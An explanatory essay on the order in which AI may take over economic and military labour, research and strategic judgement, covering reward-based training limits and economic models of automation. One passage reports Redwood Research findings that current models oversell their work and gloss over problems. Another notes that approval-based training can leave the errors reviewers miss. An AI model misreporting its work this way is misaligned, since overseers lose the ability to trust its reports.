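# Which tasks AI takes over first: economic and military labour, research, or strategic judgement

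## What order is AI expected to follow, and what counts as labour, research and strategy?

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern how fast it will take over tasks from people. A smaller literature concerns the order in which it will do so, and one sequence recurs there. In this sequence, AI first takes over most economic and military work, such as processing forms, driving, writing routine code and moving supplies. Research and development (R and D) comes next. High-level decisions about what a company, an army or a state should try to achieve stay with people longest.

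The order matters because each change shapes the conditions in which the next one arrives. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares two worlds. In one, AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a computer) have already spread through the economy. In the other, a breakthrough produces superintelligence while governments and companies still look much as they do now. In the first world, large numbers of people lose their jobs, but people also get practice at managing agents, which nobody in the second world has had.

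### The three categories and their borders

Labour, or execution work, means carrying out tasks whose goals someone else has set. The tasks can be mental or physical, so a tax clerk and a crane driver both do labour. Research and development means producing new knowledge, designs or methods, including better AI. Strategic judgement means choosing aims, priorities and commitments under uncertainty. The results of these choices come late, and nobody can rerun a choice to test the alternative.

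Job titles don't match the categories of labour, research and strategy well. A general's staff spend most of their time executing a plan the general has chosen, by working out routes, counting fuel, collating reports and drafting orders. A scientist does something close to strategy when she decides which problem to work on for the next five years. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made a similar distinction within biomedical research. He classed developing techniques, implementing experiments and modelling biological systems as scientific research, and resource allocation and project management as research direction. Research direction requires someone to weigh competing proposals by their drawbacks and benefits for people as well as their technical merit. His later essay, *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, suggests that this work becomes more important as AI makes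 implementation easier, because the main question is then what to build first.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) further divides the upper layer into direction-setting and authorization. Direction-setting is deciding which research questions to pursue and which experiments to run. Authorization is approving a step whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if the decision were wrong, such as an expensive training run or the release of a model. The paper makes this distinction for AI companies, but it also applies elsewhere. For example, a physicist sets direction by choosing a topic, and a ministry gives authorization by agreeing to pay for the accelerator.

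*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), as summarised by Georgia Tech, divides even a single decision into data about a situation, a prediction that interprets the data, a judgement about how best to act given one's goals and values, and an action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, and Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, though war may supply little of either. Much of what people call strategy is prediction under this scheme, such as estimating how many ships a rival will send or whether an ally will hold. AI could therefore do most of the work that goes into a strategic decision and still leave the judgement to a person.

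AI can speed up research without automating it. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) lists four ways this can happen. AI can make scientists more productive; take over work in the production of consumer goods, which frees people to become scientists; raise economic growth, which pays for more science; and do parts of the scientific process itself, such as generating ideas and running experiments. Only the last involves AI doing researchers' work. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposed a strict test for AI research, under which it is fully automated when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%.

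### Who holds the order

No single text established the order, and its oldest part comes from economists. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) reviews several theories of which tasks are hard for machines, including Murnane and Levy's 2004 theory that machines take over routine tasks more readily than non-routine ones. Autor added in 2013 that novel tasks are harder to automate than long-established ones. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, an early model by the economist Robin Hanson, computers start with the few jobs where their advantage over people is strongest and end up doing most jobs. In management research, *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) describes a first phase within a firm in which AI automates routine, codifiable tasks and leaves the structure of decision-making largely as it was.

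Drexler gave the fullest early account of the last step, from execution to strategy. He distinguished fast tactical tasks, such as guiding a missile or trading securities, from high-level strategy. In tactical tasks, a side that waits for a human decision may lose, so competition pushes people to hand control to machines. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, but they are less urgent and their criteria may be ambiguous. Leaders can also draw on a machine's competence and still make the choice themselves. He wrote, "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options." He expected senior decision makers to keep their authority unless someone forcibly dislodged them.

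Drexler does not, however, support the other half of the order, in which ordinary labour comes before research. His report treats the automation of AI research as the source of the other AI services. He also discusses a list, from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), of areas in which one system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. The list includes economic production, technology development and strategic planning, in the same order as the three stages, but it is not a timetable, because a full superintelligence would excel at all of them.

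Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, suggests that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, might be very good at engineering and poor at strategy, chiefly because developers can check engineering work quickly but strategy only after years. Drexler's argument does not depend on this claim about ability. Lee adds that an AI with mediocre strategic intuition might still decide better than people by thinking much longer and with less ego. Seth Herd, replying to the post, doubted the main argument because an AI can learn from the recorded successes and failures of others, as people do.

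The clearest description of AI taking over labour before research is Forethought's "turbocharged economy" scenario. Agents carry out increasingly ambitious tasks, many sectors grow, and research speeds up but still needs humans. AI begins to improve itself in earnest only later. Forethought presents this as one of three illustrative paths and does not predict it.

The three-stage order therefore combines claims about different things. Drexler's argument is about who will keep the right to decide, Lee writes about what AI will be good at, and Forethought's scenario is about what AI does in the economy.

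### Capability, use and authority

AI has the capability for a task when it can do the task to the required standard. It is in use when it actually does the task, and it has authority when it may decide without human approval. Pistillo and colleagues define a complete "handoff" of AI research as one in which the agents have both the capability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions.

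Cost explains much of the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts a task as economically exposed only if available technology can reliably do a nontrivial share of its core work, and do it cheaply enough that typical employers in that country would cut human labour on that share. A task does not count if the technology helps workers without reducing their hours.

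AI faces other obstacles to gaining authority. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) classifies the advantages people may retain over AI into four types: physical skill, relationships, institutional authority and tacit judgement. Better models can erode an advantage in tacit judgement, but they have much less effect on one that exists because a statute or contract requires a named person to sign. Paul Christiano made a related distinction in *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), which separates faster growth and falling wages from a third effect of AI, that human values would no longer be the only force shaping the future.

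The order can hold in one of these senses and fail in another. If AI became a better judge of wars and markets than any person before it could stack goods in a warehouse, the order would be wrong about capability. It could still be right about authority for decades, because presidents and boards could take AI's advice but still make the final decisions. AI can also get authority before its judgement is as good as a person's. An air-defence system may have permission to fire because a person would be too slow, even if an officer with an hour to think would choose better.

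### A shipping firm and a brigade

A shipping firm might load containers, file customs forms, design a hull and decide whether to leave a market. An army brigade might similarly carry ammunition, sort drone video, design a jammer (a transmitter that blocks enemy radio signals) and advise on opening a second front.

| Work | Category | Capability: AI can do it | Use: AI does it | Authority: AI may decide |
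|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading containers; carrying ammunition | Physical labour | Machines cope with odd loads, bad weather and rough ground | The port or brigade runs them and assigns fewer people | They reroute or halt loads without a supervisor's consent |
| Filing customs forms; sorting drone video | Desk labour | Error rates match those of trained staff | People see only the exceptions | AI submits the declaration, or passes on a target, unchecked |
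| Designing a hull; designing a jammer | Research and development | The design meets its specification in trials | Engineers build from AI's drawings | AI fixes the design and releases the money |
| Leaving a market; opening a second front | Strategic judgement | Its advice serves the stated aims better than the leaders' own choices | Leaders seek the advice and act on it | AI commits the firm or the troops |

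In the three-stage order, AI moves down the table. It takes over the containers, ammunition, forms and video first, then the hull and the jammer, then the market and the front. Individual cells are less clear-cut than the rows suggest. If AI completes every customs form but the law requires a human signature, AI is capable of the work and is used for it, but lacks the authority to sign. Designing the hull is an engineering problem, but choosing between a fast ship and a fuel-efficient one is a bet on fuel prices over the ship's life, so that choice belongs in the bottom row. The brigade only advises on the second front, and someone higher up decides, so an AI that replaced the brigade's planners would take over strategic work without gaining any strategic authority.

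Different parts of a firm or an army can also move through the stages at different times. *Cyborg periods*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes each domain as moving separately from a human period, to a mixed period in which people and AI together outperform either alone, to a period in which people add nothing. According to the post, global supply chains have been in the mixed period for decades, while "leading a company" is still in the human period. The shipping firm would then be in both periods at once.

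### Tactical and strategic decisions

Clarke and Whittlestone classify automated military decisions as tactical or strategic by where the AI system operates. Tactical decisions come from "in-theatre" systems, such as those that patrol a border, while strategic decisions come from "out-of-theatre" systems, which predict conflicts or plan strategy. Border systems might accidentally start firing on one another, which could result in a war crime at the tactical level or a strategic-level decision to start or escalate a war, up to attacks on cities or the use of nuclear weapons. An out-of-theatre system might instead give a false warning of an imminent attack.

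Drexler sorts the same tasks by speed and stakes. A nuclear counterstrike shows why location and speed are both imperfect guides to what counts as strategy, since it would be over quickly but the stakes could hardly be higher. Drexler answers that American planners have worked out and revised the strategy over decades, and that the fast response merely carries it out. Similarly, an article in Small Wars Journal on war between AGI systems argues that humans must make the decision to start a war, but that military systems must be ready to defend themselves without human authorization once an enemy attacks.

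The border example shows why any such division of decisions is hard to maintain. A brigade's superiors can reserve the decision to open a second front and still end up with one because automated guns in a quiet sector returned fire. Although no one would have given AI strategic authority, a few tactical permissions would have had the same effect. Clarke and Whittlestone add that automation is likely to make military decision-making faster and more complex even where people stay involved, which could make mistakes and high-risk choices more likely. For example, a leader with four minutes to act on a machine's warning still has the authority to decide but little opportunity to use it.

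### The rival orders

The main alternative order puts research first. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI that can substitute for human researchers drives a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and explosive industrial expansion is a likely result. Human decision-making struggles to keep up. This order swaps labour and research, and leaves people making the major decisions, at least for a time. A commenter on *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?* argues that competition between states will push them to automate research on AI, chips, cyber operations and weapons before labour in general. For example, a brigade would get an AI-designed jammer while soldiers still carried its ammunition.

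The other rival view is that AI takes over desk labour early and physical labour last. As early as 2013, Frey and Osborne named perception and manipulation as bottlenecks to automation, along with social and creative intelligence, in work that *Modeling Progress in AI* reviews. *High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation* (2024) also found that manual tasks were at relatively low risk. On this view, AI would process the customs forms long before it moved the containers. The two rival views are compatible, since research could come first, then desk work, then physical work.

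The 2024 study also placed management, planning, supervision and leadership among the tasks most susceptible to AI, which seems to conflict with the final stage of the order. Some of the conflict is only apparent, because much managerial planning is scheduling, which is execution work, and because susceptibility concerns what AI is able to do, not what it has the authority to do. Still, the study does not support the expectation that AI will be slow at everything managers do.

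Forethought's essay describes another possibility, in which AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it transforms the rest of the economy. People would then use AI for strategy early, but strategy could still be the last area where they give it authority. *Which questions can't we punt?*, a forum essay on what AI strategists can safely postpone, says that the order in which capabilities will arrive is unclear, and that AI could become good at strategic research relatively early or relatively late. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* treats the real-world strategic skill of chief executives, generals and presidents as its own milestone, but leaves open whether that skill would arrive separately from general AI or together with it.

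## Is strategic judgement harder to train into AI than other skills?

Strategic judgement is probably harder to train with current methods, because developers improve AI by grading its work, and grades for strategy are slow, scarce and noisy. This is a fair reason to expect AI to become good at strategy later than at coding or mathematics, but a weaker reason to expect a long delay, since developers have several ways around the shortage of grades and some already work on a small scale.

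### How training by reward works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it by reward (reinforcement learning). The model is given a problem and writes an answer, with some randomness so that its answers vary. A checker scores the answer, for example 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A second network estimates what score to expect, and the software subtracts that estimate from the actual score. The software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output), making the words in the answer more likely next time if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. The cycle then repeats.

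Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran this cycle on a small model with competition mathematics problems. At each step the model wrote 1,024 answers, and a simple program compared each final answer with an answer key. Sixty steps, or 61,440 graded answers, took about three hours on one machine with eight graphics processors. The model's score on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 71.6% to 79.8%.

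A single grade carries very little information, because a zero doesn't show which line of the reasoning went wrong and a one may reward a lucky guess. The method works because luck averages out over thousands of answers, so it needs a checker that is fast, cheap and nearly always right. For code, the checker is usually a set of tests that run the program and compare its output with the correct output.

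When a task has no answer key, developers can collect people's preferences between answers and train a separate "reward model" to predict them and grade the AI's work. This is also fast, but it teaches the AI to write what people prefer. People's preferences are usually a good guide to the quality of a chat reply, but they could be far off for a plan to pull a shipping firm out of a market, and nobody would find out for years.

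### Verifier's law and fuzzy tasks

The AI researcher Jason Wei wrote in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Writing software for customs forms has most of the five properties he listed as making a task easy to verify, while deciding whether to leave a market has almost none.

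| Property | Software that fills in customs forms | Leaving a market |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | The form is complete and correct | Directors may still disagree ten years later |
| A check takes seconds | Tests run in seconds | Results arrive over years |
| Many solutions can go through the check at once | Thousands of versions run in parallel | The firm leaves once or stays |
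| The score follows quality closely | Tests miss some faults | Fuel prices and luck can outweigh the choice |
| Solutions can be ranked | By the share of tests passed | Nobody sees the profits of the option not taken |

Some tasks, including strategy, are harder to check than to attempt. Wei's example is a novel diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but takes years to test on a general population. He also pointed out that people can make a task easier to check by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a good set of tests. He expected AI to have a "jagged edge of intelligence" and be much better at tasks it can verify.

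Wei's evidence supports the law better for tasks that are easy to check than for tasks that are hard to check. AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks, and nearly all of them are easy to check, so AI does seem to learn such tasks quickly. But as Wei noted, a benchmark that is hard to check would be unlikely to become popular. Few people have therefore measured progress on hard-to-check tasks, and there is little evidence of how slow it has been.

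The alignment researcher Jan Leike drew a related distinction in "Crisp and fuzzy tasks", a 2024 post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) build on it in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. Crisp tasks, such as mathematical proofs, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

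Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, which they call hard to supervise. Fuzziness alone is less of an obstacle. Nobody can fully specify what a bus looks like, for example, but people are good at judging whether a photograph contains one and can train AI to do it. One of their examples of a hard-to-supervise task is steering a body of research and dividing resources among its branches, which is strategic work. They also point to nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether until experiments and a new theory led them to abandon the idea. A model trained at the time on physicists' approval would have learned to say that the aether existed.

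Training on human approval can also make errors harder to find. If reviewers catch only some kinds of mistake, training removes those and leaves the rest. Bowkis and colleagues expect the surviving errors to be the ones people are least likely to notice. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes something like this in practice. It found that models oversell their work and gloss over problems, mostly on large tasks and tasks that a program can't easily check.

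There may not even be an agreed standard for approval. Thane Ruthenis argues in the prize-winning essay *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* that the main obstacle to automating wisdom is the lack of a definition precise enough to show whether an attempt had succeeded.

### How many decisions it takes to recognise a good strategist

Suppose, generously, that every strategic decision turns out to be clearly right or clearly wrong. One strategist is right 50% of the time, no better than a coin, and another is right 55% of the time. A standard statistical test might allow a 5% risk of mistaking luck for a real difference in either direction, and require an 80% chance of detecting the better strategist's edge. The number of decisions needed is then

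n = ((1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 780

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. At ten such decisions a year, the test would take 78 years. After only ten years and 100 decisions, a coin would have scored 55 or better about 18% of the time. The model that Yin and colleagues trained received more than 780 grades in a single three-minute step.

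The number of decisions needed to identify a good strategist depends heavily on the size of their edge. A strategist who is right 60% of the time would stand out after about 190 decisions, and one who is right 70% of the time after fewer than 50, or about five years. Outcomes can therefore be used to identify a brilliant or hopeless strategist within a career, but they are much less useful for detecting the small improvements that training accumulates. Real decisions also provide less information than this calculation assumes. Ten investments made during the same boom succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than ten independent decisions would.

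The 78-year figure, however, applies to one strategist working alone. If 78 firms each let copies of the same AI make ten decisions a year, they would produce 780 results a year. Training can also work without proof that each change was an improvement, as long as the changes help on average. Pooling results would solve much of the shortage, but each result would take just as long to arrive. The firms would also have to let an AI make hundreds of expensive decisions before anyone knew whether it was good at them.

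### What evolution selected for

Lee argues that AI companies can't wait years for feedback on each decision, whereas humans evolved over hundreds of thousands of years in which natural selection strongly favoured wisdom.

Engineering ability was under much less evolutionary pressure. Once one person has invented a spear, everyone else can copy it, and a prehistoric human with the talent to design a jumbo jet would have gained little from it. Lee compares engineering with mental arithmetic. The brain has tens of billions of neurons, yet most people struggle to add 3,141,593 and 2,718,282 in their heads, because their ancestors never needed to. He suggests that people may be inefficient at engineering too, and fail to notice because every other animal is worse. If so, AI could overtake people in engineering fairly easily and still struggle to beat human strategists. Moravec's paradox, the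 observation that perception and movement are harder for machines than formal reasoning, often gets a similar evolutionary explanation.

The evolutionary argument is plausible for judgements about whom to trust or when to run away, but much less convincing for the decisions of firms and states. Humans evolved in small groups, where nobody had to choose between two shipping markets or plan a campaign across a continent, so evolution no more prepared us for modern strategy than for building jumbo jets. Lee holds the view tentatively, and his firmest claim is only that AI is unlikely to surpass people in engineering and wisdom at exactly the same time.

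### Learning from recorded cases

The most serious challenge to the argument from slow feedback is Seth Herd's reply to Lee that AI can learn from recorded cases. Generals don't become good by fighting 780 wars. If they can learn from history instead, AI could learn from far more of it, since it can read more than they can.

Lee granted the point but doubted that people can learn very much from others' experiences. People pass on surprising stories more often than ordinary ones, and they leave out details that contradict their beliefs. A reader also needs some judgement to begin with to draw the right lesson from a story. He guessed that someone who wasn't very wise could study others' experiences for decades and improve by perhaps one standard deviation.

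Researchers have begun to derive grades from recorded human work. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) used citations to judge which scientific ideas were good. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) trained a grader to score published papers, prize-winning fiction and encyclopaedia articles above the writing of current models. Both methods can quickly grade work that has no answer key. However, they reward what a community valued, even if the community was wrong. Citations would have favoured the aether theory before physicists abandoned it.

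In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models' judgement against outcomes instead of opinions. They collected records of AI agents working on software and machine-learning tasks and looked for points where an agent could have gone in either of two directions and the later record showed which was better. They then asked 14 models to choose a direction without seeing what came next. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the better direction with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The best model scored 59.7%.

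Accuracy was lower when the evidence arrived later, averaging 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible at the decision point and 21.0% when only substantial later work could settle the matter. Some of that drop may reflect questions that nobody could have answered in advance. But we would also expect a drop if delay makes judgement difficult, and strategic decisions have much longer delays than any in the test.

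Pan and colleagues also found that this kind of judgement can be trained. They had a "teacher" model explain the better choice after seeing the outcomes, then trained a "student" model on the explanations. The student chose better on new tasks and completed more of a separate set of software tasks. This supports Herd, but an important reservation is that many of the forks came from repeated attempts at the same task, so the record showed how both choices turned out. That is rarely true of historical decisions, where a historian can find out how a second front went, for example, but not how the war would have gone without it.

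The same study bears on Lee's caveat that longer thought might make up for mediocre intuition. Pan and colleagues varied how much two models reasoned before choosing. Going from the lowest to the highest setting lowered one model's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and raised the other's by 2.2. The models reasoned longest on the forks with the most distant evidence, where they did worst. Two models on one test aren't enough to settle the question, but longer thought seems to do little to make up for information that doesn't exist yet. Lee was also less confident in his caveat by the time he answered Herd, and wrote that much longer thinking might not bring a very big advantage.

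### Forecasts, games and good code

Another objection is that AI is already improving at things no test measures. Models now write simpler code, clearer documentation and programs that are easier for other people to maintain. If AI could learn only what a program can check, it would be much worse at all of these.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that writing is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people can judge it reliably even though they can't specify what makes it good. Similarly, an experienced programmer can recognise a tidy program in minutes. A decision to leave a market can't be judged that quickly, so progress on code quality is weak evidence about strategy.

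Forecasting is a more direct way to grade strategic thinking. A plan to stay in a shipping market depends on the answers to many smaller questions, such as whether a rival will order new ships by June or a port will raise its fees. The answers soon become known, and an AI can make hundreds of such forecasts in a day. Its forecasting record would be some evidence of its strategic ability long before the plan succeeded or failed.

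Forecasts cover only part of strategy, though. A forecast of the firm's profits if it leaves the market can be scored only if it leaves, so the firm can never check both sides of its most important comparison, between leaving and staying. Forecasting also doesn't settle which aims are worth pursuing, a decision that Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgement. An AI can replay a strategy game such as Civilization thousands of times to see what happens under each option, but the designers have already fixed the rules and decided what counts as winning.

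### Why very large software tasks fell early

If ease of checking matters as much as Wei thinks, AI should be able to do enormous tasks that are easy to check, but struggle with much smaller ones that are hard to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports roughly this pattern for software engineering (SWE). It estimates that, as of March 2026, public models succeeded about half the time on easily checked software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, provided the tasks needed few new ideas. Those tasks were around 20 times as long as the ones the models could manage in the more varied test set of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Redwood had expected them to be about four times as long.

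Redwood also gave AI two software projects that would each take a person between 3 and 30 years. The AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code was poor, and the AI often chose bad priorities or stopped too soon, but it could keep running tests and correcting its mistakes. On a difficult AI research task, it made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress, and it was bad at finding ideas and deciding which ones to spend time on.

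Verifier's law says that easy checking helps developers during training. Redwood adds that it also helps the AI at work, because the AI can write its own tests and keep improving its solution until it passes. Redwood thinks this second benefit is larger. The gap between tasks that AI can check for itself and tasks that only its trainers can check seemed much wider than the gap between tasks that only its trainers can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

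Better training signals might therefore not be enough for strategy. A general who opens a second front in the wrong place can't try again the same afternoon, as a programmer or an AI can when a software design fails. Even a well-trained AI strategist would have to get most of its large decisions right the first time, without the repeated correction that made up for poor judgement in Redwood's projects.

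### Does skill carry over from checkable to uncheckable tasks?

All of this would matter much less if training on checkable tasks produced general good judgement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks it largely does. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he told Dwarkesh Patel that his one bit of fundamental long-term uncertainty about reaching AI that matches a "country of geniuses" concerned tasks that nobody can verify, such as planning a Mars mission or writing a novel. He was still almost certain that AI would learn to do them, because he already saw "substantial generalization" from checkable to uncheckable tasks. Patel objected that people become good at both kinds of task, and that Amodei's emphasis on verification suggested doubt about how well the models generalise.

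In these experiments, training on checkable problems improved open-ended conversation, but much less than training on conversation did. Yin and colleagues kept the training method and the number of problems constant and changed only the kind of problem and how answers were graded. Training on mathematics with an answer key raised the model's success rate on one test of open-ended conversation from 4.3% to 29.9%. Training instead on conversation graded by a reward model raised it to 61.2%. Another model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions still reached only 30.3%.

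Transfer in the other direction was stronger. The model trained on conversation scored 79.2% on the mathematics problems, almost the same as the model trained on mathematics, though its training used no answer key. A model can therefore sometimes learn a checkable skill without training on easily verified answers, which counts against a strict reading of Wei's law.

An earlier experiment was less encouraging. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) trained a model on mathematics. After the first 100 steps, its accuracy had risen by 1.74% in mathematics and fallen by 0.31% on other subjects, and the gap widened with further training before levelling off. Redwood Research likewise judged that taste, meaning good instincts in cases that aren't straightforward, doesn't carry over well between domains and was improving substantially more slowly than AI's general ability to work as an agent. It thought faster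 progress in the initial text-prediction stage of training could change this.

None of these experiments tests strategy. People can judge conversation well, so even complete transfer from mathematics to conversation would not show whether training transfers to strategy, which is harder to judge. Experiments on AI that does research have the same limit. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had AI work on ten known kinds of bad model behaviour that existing tests can measure, and warns that its results may not extend to open-ended work that is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure transfer to a task without some way to evaluate performance on it.

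One proposal is to test AI on finished research projects whose results appeared after its training data ends. Researchers could test strategic judgement the same way, by giving a model the files on a past decision, asking what it would have done and comparing its choice with what happened. They would still need about 780 decisions to detect accuracy five percentage points better than chance, but many organisations could supply them, so nobody would have to wait 78 years. Timing is a harder constraint, because a decision would have to be recent enough that the model hasn't read how it ended, but old enough for the result to be known. That excludes most decisions whose results take a decade to appear, unless researchers test older and weaker models.

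## What does economics say about which tasks are automated first?

Economic models predict that firms will first automate tasks that take a lot of paid time, come up often and suit machines better than people. Strategic decisions take little paid time, so firms have only a weak financial reason to automate them early. That reason grows stronger as machines take over the surrounding work, because the remaining human steps then slow down everything else. The models don't imply that strategy must come last, and in several of them the last human task could equally be a physical job such as rewiring a house.

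### Machines get the tasks they do more cheaply

Economists usually model production as a set of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. Joseph Zeira used this approach in 1998, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed it further. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write the output of a single task as

Y = (a × K) + (b × L)

where K is the amount of capital (machines and software), L is the amount of labour, and a and b are how much one unit of each produces. If a unit of capital costs r and a unit of labour costs w, the firm uses capital when

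a ÷ r ≥ b ÷ w

A machine takes over a task if it produces at least as much per dollar as a person does. Suppose a clerk earns $40 an hour and files four customs forms in that time, so each form costs $10. Software that files a form for $1 will replace the clerk, even if it is slower. A robot that moves a container for $12 won't replace a dockworker who does it for $8, even if the robot is stronger. It would if the dockworker's wage doubled, because each container would then cost $16 to move by hand.

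This rule explains when a firm automates a task, but the order also depends on which tasks machines can do cheaply. Jones and Tonetti assume that the next tasks to be automated will, on average, have above-average labour costs. They justify this with Moravec's paradox. People are slow at many tasks that are easy for machines, such as arithmetic, so those tasks take up many paid hours. The assumption is plausible, but Jones and Tonetti leave testing it to future work.

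### Wages, volume and stakes

Automating a task has a fixed cost, so it pays off only if the task is done often enough. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of training or adapting a model to the task model and finds that AI's advantage over people then depends on the scale of the task. If the fixed cost is F, and each repetition costs p with a person and c with a machine, automation breaks even after F ÷ (p − c) repetitions. With a fixed cost of $450,000 and a saving of $9 a form, the shipping firm breaks even after 50,000 forms, which would take three months at 200,000 forms a year.

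Suppose that once every five years the firm considers leaving a market, and each time uses $100,000 worth of directors' and analysts' time. Even if AI did all this work for free, the firm would need more than twenty years to recover $450,000.

The stakes of the decision are much larger than the directors' wages. If a wrong choice costs $200 million, an adviser that cuts the chance of error by one percentage point is worth $2 million per decision, or 20 times those wages. An adviser that raises the chance of error by one point does equal damage. So the firm has little reason to replace its directors to save money but a strong reason to seek better advice, perhaps quite early. It will struggle to tell whether the advice is better, because detecting a small improvement takes hundreds of decisions.

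Lashkari and colleagues apply their economic model to computer vision, where a firm may have to train or adapt an AI model for a particular task. A general-purpose AI model spreads much of that cost over many tasks. Rare tasks would then be less protected from automation, since the extra cost of using AI for one might be little more than the cost of supplying the right documents and checking the answer.

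### Weak links

The gain from automating a task also depends on how well plentiful output from one task can make up for scarce output from another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Above 1, more of one task can largely replace another. Below 1, every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit the total, so economists call them weak links. For two tasks, the production function of Jones and Tonetti is

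Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5, both exponents equal −1, which leaves

Y = 1 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

If each task produces 1, total output is 0.5. If a machine makes the first task ten times as productive, output rises to 0.91. Even if the first task becomes infinitely productive, output only doubles, to 1, because the second task hasn't changed.

More generally, if the automated tasks account for a share s of costs, making them infinitely productive multiplies output by (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, at about 2% of US output, and to cognitive work, at about a third. The formula gives these gains:

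| Elasticity | Software (2%) | All cognitive work (33%) | One of two equal tasks (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The choice of elasticity matters a great deal. *Comment on Barnett 2025*, a post about an estimate of AI's effect on growth, gives an even wider range: a thousandfold increase in remote workers would raise output 300-fold at an elasticity of 10, but only 1.5-fold to threefold at 0.5.

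Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, partly because most studies find that capital and labour substitute poorly for each other. They also point out that a chip holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. That is what we'd expect if computing power is a poor substitute for everything else. But this evidence comes from computers that people had to direct, and AI agents may need much less direction.

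Jones and Tonetti's history of the US economy also supports the idea of weak links. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but existing machines had kept improving, the private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth. Most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks. The result depends heavily on the rate of automation. By asking ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in each decade, Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines took over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, the lower bound on how much faster machines improved than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

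According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, weak links are the main reason many economists expect less from AI than its developers do. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices at enormous speed while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly, according to Conversable Economist's summary of his essay, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

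Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes how long the weak links will last. Jones projects the past century's slow automation forward, which leaves a long tail of tasks for people. A sufficiently general AI could take over much of that tail at once, and the elasticity would then hardly matter. The arithmetic seems right, and Jones and Tonetti's own model supports it. In that model, if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once the last weak links are automated. If automation follows the broader historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.

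Jones and Tonetti suggest five tasks that people might keep for several decades as weak links, and only one of them, negotiating a delicate business deal, is much like strategy. The others are helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport.

### Amdahl's law and the last human step

Computer engineers have a similar rule for time, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a machine does a share p of a process s times faster, the whole process becomes

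1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose designing a hull takes 100 days, of which 90 go on calculations and drawings and 10 on deciding what kind of ship to build. AI that does the first part 100 times faster cuts it to 0.9 days. The project still takes 10.9 days, so it is only about 9 times faster. If AI could speed up 99 of the 100 days by the same factor, the project would take 1.99 days and be about 50 times faster.

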